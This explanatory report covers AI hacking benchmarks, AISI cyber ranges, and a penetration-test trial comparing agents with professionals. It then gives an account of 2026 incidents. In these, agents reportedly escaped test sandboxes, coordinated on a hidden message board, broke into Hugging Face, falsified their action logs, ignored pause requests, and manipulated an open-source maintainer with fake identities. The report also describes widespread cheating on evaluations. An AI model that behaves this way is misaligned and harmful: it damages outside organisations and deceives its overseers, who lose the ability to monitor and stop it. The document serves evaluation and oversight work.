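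*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym from the same team, tests agents on finding a flaw, triggering it and writing the patch, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. "E2E" stands for end-to-end, which here means the life of a vulnerability from discovery to repair, not an end-to-end attack.

### Using a flaw: ExploitGym

An input that crashes Larkfield's booking program would annoy patients, but it would not give the gang access to their files. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step, which is turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The agent gets an input that triggers the flaw, a description, the source code and two hours. Of the 898 flaws, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent can reach the flag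 only by running code with privileges it should not have.

An attempt counts as a success only if the agent captures the flag and AI judges, after reading the record of the attempt, confirm that it used the intended flaw. Human experts had labelled 58 attempts, and one judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. The researchers switched off common security defences for the main runs, then repeated the successful runs with the defences on.

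| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The top two models are much closer on flags than on successes. When a model used a different flaw from the one it was given, it had usually noticed a more useful one nearby while studying the original. Leaving those cases out makes the comparison fair, since every model then faces the same problem. But a real attacker who found an easier way in would use it, so the flag count matters at least as much for judging danger.

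Ordinary defences still stopped 112 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits. The developers had disabled their safeguards for these runs, so the results show what the models can do, which is more than the public could get them to do. With OpenAI's default safeguards on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task.

Mythos Preview's success rate of 17% (157 of 898) looks low partly because some of these flaws are impossible to exploit. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of them allow a full exploit with defences off. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks. It also had only one attempt at each task. When the researchers allowed six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks throughout, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within half an hour.

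### Results from the autumn of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym in September 2026, compared with 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. These scores can't be reliably compared with the May results to measure progress. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the tasks in the original study, but Machine Heart lists it at 25.95% in the results accompanying OpenAI's June release. The gap is presumably due to different test conditions.

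Scores on another test, ExploitBench, rose even faster. The test covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives partial credit for 16 steps on the way to a full exploit (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). In May, Mythos Preview produced full exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100%.

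OpenAI suspects that this score is too high because Astra had learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze. The drop from 100% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorized, since the newer flaws may be harder. But memory of published exploits cannot account for the 39%, and Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. Based on such tests and on trials by human experts, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework.

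Anthropic also reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests of hacking skill.

### Cheating

A capture-the-flag score is a valid measure of hacking skill only if the agent got the flag without cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that breaks the rules or lies outside the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Examples include looking up the solution online and attacking the testing software instead of the target. AISI had another AI model read the full record of each attempt and mark any cheating. Cheating occurred in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations, and every model tried it at least some of the time without being prompted to.

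The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The true rates may be higher, because the monitoring model can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences largely to how each developer trains its models.

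These rates do not show how much cheating inflates scores, because many attempts to cheat fail. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and submits 60 correct flags, eight of which it got by cheating. A score of 60% is too high. Removing the eight gives 52%, which may be too low, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The honest score lies between the two, and working out even this range requires reading the transcripts.

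AISI reads them before it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its results, but its staff cannot rule out cheating they failed to notice. Asking the models is not reliable either, because when questioned they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. Checking by hand also takes time that testers may not have before a release. Cheating significantly disrupted METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

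Cheating can be a safety problem as well as a measurement problem. When AISI mistakenly set up one task with no solution, the model working on it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during runs of ExploitGym.

### Isolated skills and perfect scores

AISI says that even expert-level tasks "only test specific skills in isolation". The tester has already chosen the target, and often the flaw, so the agent doesn't have to decide which of Larkfield's machines is worth reaching. Being good at one skill also doesn't guarantee being good at the next. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had improved at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 model on AISI's narrow tasks, but only a November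 2025 model on its cyber ranges.

For similar reasons, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cautions against comparing scores from different benchmarks as if they were on the same scale, or treating them as estimates of how likely a real incident is. For example, solving 40% of ExploitGym does not mean that a model has a 40% chance of breaking into a company.

Tests also stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100% on the 35 tasks Anthropic runs from *Cybench*, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions, although Mythos Preview had ten times as many successes on ExploitGym. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test because its models score too close to the maximum. Finding vulnerabilities, the skill defenders need first, is now especially hard to measure. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws in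 source code that still left room for much higher scores. OpenAI uses one called SEC-bench Pro, which contains 183 flaws in browser software, and Astra had already scored 85.4% on it by September, according to noze.

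## Tests of complete attacks on simulated and working networks

An agent attacking Larkfield's network would need to do more than break into one machine. It would have to work out which of the machines it could reach was worth attacking, keep track of the passwords it had found, and notice when a line of attack had stopped working. Testers look for these abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent can damage without harming anyone, and on working networks whose owners have agreed to the test.

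### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets, or sections of the network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it then has to find vulnerabilities, steal login details, move between machines and reach a protected database. In the Larkfield story, the equivalent test would place the gang inside the clinics' network and see whether it could reach the patient files.

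AISI's designers arranged the 32 steps in a chain and planted a vulnerability wherever the agent needs one. This guarantees a route to the database, which an attacker can't assume exists at a real company. When an attempt fails, AISI can still measure progress by counting the steps the agent completed before it stalled or ran out of tokens.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* says it has seven steps. It still proved harder than The Last Ones.

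In both ranges people choose the target and set the goal, and the agent decides everything after that.

### How far successive models got

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit it uses to estimate time horizons. An attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 at the 100-million-token limit.

The early models never came close to finishing the attack. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ten runs each, with a limit of 10 million tokens. Models from late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, got 15 runs at that limit and five at 100 million. None of them finished, but five failures are weak evidence that a model can't finish, since one that succeeds 30% of the time would still fail all five runs about one time in six. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got ten runs at the higher limit and completed an average of 16 of the 32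 steps, but never finished.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, finishing 2 of 10 attempts according to the first reports and 3 of 10 according to a post that AISI published in May. With either count, the two models effectively tied, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

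AISI then received a later snapshot of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI pointed out that large jumps in ability do not always need a new model release. This matters for testing before release because a developer may keep training a model after the testers have finished with it.

| Model | Complete attempts at The Last Ones | Average steps, where reported |
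|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |

Over a long chain of steps, a small improvement in skill can double the success rate from 30% to 60%. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that an agent stops at the first one it fails. An agent that gets past each step 96.3% of the time will finish about 30% of its attempts. Raising the per-step rate to 98.4% doubles the number it finishes. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a model can go from never finishing to usually finishing in a few months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed the limits on autonomous attacks to unreliability, which could disappear just as quickly.

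The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones. The range therefore had few steps left for measuring further progress. The article puts the best open-weight models about seven months behind on this range.

The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure doesn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded three times, which shows that it could get through the office systems and attack the industrial equipment in a simulated plant that nobody was defending.

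### What an empty control room leaves out

Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, a burst of failed logins might lead somebody to disconnect the machine.

Detection could make an agent much less likely to finish an attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. The chance of completing all 32 unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%, so an agent that finishes 60% of its attempts on the empty range would finish about 12%. With a 1% chance of detection at each step, it would finish about 43%. Both detection rates are invented, and AISI's early ranges could not be used to measure the true rate, which would vary between companies. Even at a 12% success rate, a gang that could afford to attack 100 companies could expect to succeed against about 12 of them.

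In April, AISI judged Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself, once it had a way in. AISI could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These qualifications reflect the range's size, its planted flaws, its lack of defenders and the model's starting point inside the network. The words "at least" reflect that the model was still making progress when its tokens ran out, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget.

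People who see the result as a turning point put more weight on the overall trend than on the single range. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that Mythos was not an isolated breakthrough and expected the capability to spread, since OpenAI had already introduced a model for security work and a Chinese company had reported progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. It also predicted that once both sides had comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage would shift to areas where people still added something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical systems and the use of insiders. The Cooling Tower result makes it seem less likely that attacks on physical systems will remain one of those areas.

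Sceptics could object that no part of AISI's description fits a well-run company, and in April that objection was sound. AISI partly agreed and started building harder ranges, because it expected that undefended ones would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

### Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, "Zero Energy", took AISI five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections: separate domains for office work, administration and research, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that detects attacks automatically. The designers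 planted no attack route and tried to leave no other way in, so they could not be sure the task was possible.

The agents started on the network without login details for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain. AISI gave them that objective and nothing else. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed (12 and 11 runs, respectively), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

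| Model | Complete runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If it had started at 6 p.m., when Larkfield's receptionists went home, it would have finished before midnight, and the median run would have finished shortly before 9:30 the next morning.

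GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones, but it did not come close to controlling a network without a planted chain. Following a route that somebody has laid is evidently easier than finding one that nobody intended. The two Astra models dealt with this difference by forming hypotheses about the hardened systems, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

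*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, on the result: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. The NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

Several things made the network easier to attack than AISI intended or than a careful company would allow. A set-up error let the models skip breaking into the outward-facing machines. A Windows feature that helps protect login details was off because it worked badly inside the simulation. The software lacked any patches issued since September 2026. Automatic detection software was running, but no person or AI system was there to respond to it. OpenAI's safeguards were also off.

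Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the test shows a big jump in ability, but does not show that anyone with the public version could use it to break into a real company. Some of the differences between the test company, Zero Energy, and a real one could make the real one easier to attack, however. Zero Energy was small, had no real users, and contained none of the forgotten servers and half-finished projects that build up over years. Users can notice an intruder, but they also choose weak passwords and open the wrong attachments, and a forgotten server is often the easiest way in. Zero Energy also ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services, which can make them harder or easier targets depending on how well they have set those services up.

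The set-up error affects the claim more directly, because an end-to-end attack includes getting in, and on Zero Energy the models could bypass part of that stage. They also did not have to steal any research, since administrative control counted as success. They showed that an agent can get from a foothold to control of a hardened network without human help. Luck is a poor explanation for their consistency, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

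GPT-6 Astra, which never failed on Zero Energy, fails often on other tests. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, gives models multi-stage scenarios in which they have to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on these scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate Irregular suite uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" category. Whether the model could successfully attack a company's network might therefore depend on the kind of problem that network poses.

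### Ranges with an active defender

After its April tests, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring, automatic detection on the machines and incident response in real time. Zero Energy supplied the automatic detection. A test in which a defender blocks the agent's access as it gains it would reveal more about the risk to a company that has a security team.

*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from the security vendor Alias Robotics, reports such tests with an AI system as the defender. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when the defender changed the network's rules during the attack, and in several military-style configurations the defender stopped every attack. The company was promoting automated defence, and the wide range suggests that the outcome depended heavily on the network and the set-up. It is still plausible that fast automated defence can hinder these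 attacks, because an agent that needs many rounds of trial and error gives the defender many chances to interfere.

The figures don't measure how that interference affects everyone else on the network. A defender on a range can cut off any machine that looks suspicious. At Larkfield, that machine may hold the day's appointments, and a false alarm at nine in the morning would leave dentists not knowing which patients were waiting. A fair test would penalize the defender for interruptions, just as it penalized the attacker for noise.

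### Agents and professionals on a university network

The most detailed trial on a working network compared AI agents with security professionals. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten professionals to look for vulnerabilities in the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, some reachable from the internet and some only from inside. Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and could work for up to ten hours over four days.

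The researchers, led from Stanford University, also built ARTEMIS, an agent that organises existing language models rather than relying on a new one. A supervising model splits the work into tasks and hands them to sub-agents, up to eight of which ran at once in this trial. A separate module checks each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. When the record of the work grows too long, the system summarises it and continues from the summary. This let ARTEMIS work for 16 hours, though the researchers counted only the first ten. Most of the existing agents they tried for comparison stopped in under two hours.

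The researchers tested two versions of ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 throughout, while the other combined several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They scored each vulnerability by its severity and by how hard it was to find and exploit, and gave less credit for those a participant had confirmed but not exploited.

| Participant | Reports | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
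| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (an earlier research agent), GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version with several models submitted nine valid reports and came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends little on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone, and third on either difficulty alone or the number of valid reports. The professional who beat it had done a good deal of reconnaissance before the official start.

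ARTEMIS's weakness was false alarms. Two of its 11 reports were wrong, as were five of the 11 from the GPT-5 version, compared with two of the 71 from the ten professionals combined. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in when the login had failed, a mistake that anyone looking at the screen would have caught. The scoring formula doesn't deduct points for false alarms, although the university's staff would have to investigate them. They would matter less to a criminal, who would only lose a little time and perhaps trigger a security alert by trying an exploit that didn't work.

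The version of ARTEMIS that came second in the study cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional at $60. A cheaper version, which used only GPT-5, cost $18 an hour and finished seventh among all the participants. The study became known for comparing the $18 and $60 rates. Over the ten hours that counted, the runner-up cost roughly $66 per valid finding and the cheaper version $30. A professional with the group's average of about seven valid findings would cost about $87 per finding. These figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched each agent throughout and could stop it at any moment.

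People and agents also missed different flaws. ARTEMIS had trouble with programs that need a graphical interface, and it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found on one machine. The professionals gave up on an older server when their browsers would not load its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in using text commands. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it had more trouble noticing where to look than knowing what to do there.

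The professionals' findings overlapped surprisingly little. Most of them found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the other vulnerabilities were found by only one or two people each. This fits Rescorla's 2004 reply to Simon that people with similar training can search the same system and notice different things, and a university network of 8,000 machines gives them many places to look.

The test did not call for an end-to-end attack, and ARTEMIS did not carry one out. The researchers chose the network and forbade destructive actions, while ARTEMIS chose which machines to examine and how. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported what it had found and moved on. That is useful for finding bugs but would hinder an attacker trying to steal something. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious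 activity that they would normally have blocked. Penetration tests usually last a week or two, which would give people more time to build on what they learned. Ten professionals are also too few for firm statistical conclusions. On the other hand, the models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the ones that solved Zero Energy.

### Governments testing their own systems

*Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reported in June that British government officials were using newer models to find vulnerabilities in the government's own software. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said these would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover.

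The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one such effort. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used AI to search code that their departments had already published. They recorded 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let an outsider bypass a login, read private data or run programs on government systems. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, which is low even if many findings were minor. However, some were already known and covered by other protections, and the figure excludes the time of the people who checked them.

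Each team designed its own process, but all of them kept a human expert in control of high-stakes decisions. One team ran the code through six AI stages, each of which challenged the conclusions of the one before, and then a team member checked every line. Another gave a model the output of conventional scanning tools to investigate. The government concluded that agents produce possible findings much faster than people can confirm them, so a careless search moves the work to an overstretched security team. Confirmed findings then had to join the ordinary queue for patches. The invented company with 10,000 flaws faced the same bottleneck.

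The trial examined code and did not send agents into live networks. A flaw in published code may be harmless on the running service because another protection blocks it, and a sound program can be unsafe if it is set up badly. AISI came closer to a real attack when it directed several models to attack its own cloud research platform, as described in a July 2026 case study. The models found a weakness that an attacker could use only by combining five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the weakness, so the finding is good evidence that the ability to combine steps, which AISI measures on its ranges, carries over to systems in daily use.

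### What each kind of network can measure

The clearest evidence about complete attacks comes from simulated networks, where researchers can let an attack run to the end, repeat it ten times from the same starting point, and give the next model an identical problem. None of this is possible on a working university network, where the first participant's discoveries lead to patches and finishing the attack would mean taking somebody's data. Evidence from working networks is therefore mostly about finding ways in.

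Working networks contain weaknesses that test designers would not think of. Tests on them also show differences between agents that do not appear in laboratory exercises. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, but on the university's network it scored nearly three times as many points in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. ARTEMIS's supervisor has far more to organise across 8,000 machines than in a short puzzle.

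The choice of model seems to matter less for finding flaws than for running long attacks. The British government found that many leading and near-leading models did comparably well at scanning code when the process around them was good, and every model that AISI tried on its cloud platform found something worth fixing. In Zero Energy, by contrast, one model never succeeded and the others always did. If this difference holds up, defenders can start looking for flaws with models they already have, while the newest models will most help anyone running a long attack against a hardened target.

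No trial described here measured whether an agent could stay hidden from people who were trying to catch it. Nobody was trying to catch the agents on AISI's ranges, and the university's IT staff had been warned. Companies sometimes hire human testers to break in without telling their security teams, and doing the same with an AI agent would fill the largest gap in this evidence. But the people best placed to notice the agent straying would then not know to watch for it. At the university, the researchers could stop an agent at three separate points, and no agent left the permitted machines. In July 2026, however, agents in one of AISI's own cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

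## Tests that turned into attacks on real systems

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked organisations that had no part in the tests. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and reached the production systems it runs for its users. Two weeks later, agents that AISI was testing tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. The targets had no warning, so the incidents resemble real crime more closely than any exercise on a cyber range does. They also challenge the fourth premise of the argument for testing early, that testing does less harm than it prevents.

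### Warning signs from May to July

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack first appeared in training, two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board, although OpenAI had not set them up to communicate. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet in ways OpenAI did not intend.

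OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, and further signs followed.

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp how the agents were communicating |
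| 27 June | An alert about unusual activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | Responders advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator rights on it | Rebuilt the service, fixed the known flaw and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of accounts | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and investigated |

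On 27 June the alarm alerted responders, who traced the activity to a hacking test. They saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and let the run continue. The alarm may not have seemed urgent because hacking is expected in such a test. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The July repair wiped the message board but could not undo what the agents had learned. During the weeks when agents could use the board, OpenAI had trained the research model that later led the attack. Some of that training rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment. Agents running on this model set up a new board within about a day of the tests resuming.

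### The break-in at Hugging Face

The tests that resumed on 7 July included ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them enough computing power to run for days. It had turned off the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

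Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had trained it to persist at tasks and collaborate with other agents.

On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's test environment. They also began to pool their work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board by 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access to its records.)

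On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts left exposed on the public internet, and it shared them on the board. The next day, agents exploited zero-days in Hugging Face's software and began running commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrative access across several groups of machines.

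OpenAI later found that agents ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and a limited amount of private data. They copied some of that data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals that pointed to an intrusion. The company shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure described an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not know which model or operator was behind it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

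OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still active, and by 19 July they had gained full control of one of its internal research clusters. That activity set off an alert, which led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July, calling the event an "unprecedented cyber incident".

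Nine days after the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own. Hugging Face had detected the attack, ended it and told the police before OpenAI knew about it.

### Why agents taking a test attacked a company

The agents were trying to cheat, and most of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the incident were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved. These unsolved tasks make up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

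Many of these tasks were probably among the 30–40% that the benchmark's makers consider impossible. That share is higher than 22%, presumably because OpenAI's scoring accepted any correct flag, however the agent obtained it. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget has a long time to look for another way to pass. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Testers therefore have to choose between a small token budget, which understates what a model can do, and a large one, which gives it more time to misbehave.

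The attack also rested on the agents' mistaken belief, formed after reading the ExploitGym paper, that OpenAI would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of setting up the new board, and could have submitted them for full marks. Instead, they searched for a way to make cheating look legitimate, and some hoped that other people's test records on Hugging Face would reveal how the scoring worked. OpenAI's first account described the aim as stealing test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think clues about the scoring mattered more.

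The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, although many had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code but did so after another agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

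None of this suggests that the agent's goal was to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers and replace credentials.

### How autonomous the attack was

The four questions about autonomy have unusually clear answers for this attack.

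OpenAI's staff gave the agents hacking exercises with instructions to use one specified flaw in one specified program. The agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target after inferring that it might hold something useful.

The agents also directed the steps. One sent hundreds of assignments to others in a wider effort to fool the scoring, and different agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, but no person sorted out the conflicts.

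People repaired the shared service and restarted the tests before the attack, but they did not approve or correct anything during it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but see no sign that anyone had noticed the attack.

The attack succeeded as an intrusion but did nothing to help the AI pass the test. It went through every stage from choosing a target to taking data, so it meets the definition of an end-to-end attack. Four months later, Google reported a fully autonomous attack by hackers, who had set out to attack somebody. In the Hugging Face attack, the AI made more of the decisions, since it also came up with the idea of attacking.

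### How far to trust the investigation

Most of what is public about the agents' reasoning comes from OpenAI or from the outside investigators it invited in. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts. But they agreed on the questions and dates with OpenAI in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It cut some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators had six days on site, too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

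The records are not fully reliable, because the agents developed ways to falsify the log of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small and obvious trials. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. The difference matters because any monitoring system relies on some record of what an agent did. The investigators did not find agents trying to alter their written reasoning, so that may be the better record to monitor for now.

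The main facts of the break-in are better established. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs of more than 17,000 events before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced the same attack from its own side.

### AISI's incident

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public acknowledgement, an agent at AISI began acting against people outside its test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges using 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

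In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run what it had sent. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment.

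AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. It did find that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being careful.

AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking, as it usually did when measuring what a model can do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within its intended scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had everything they needed.

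On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. By then the activity had been going on for three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, and nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened.

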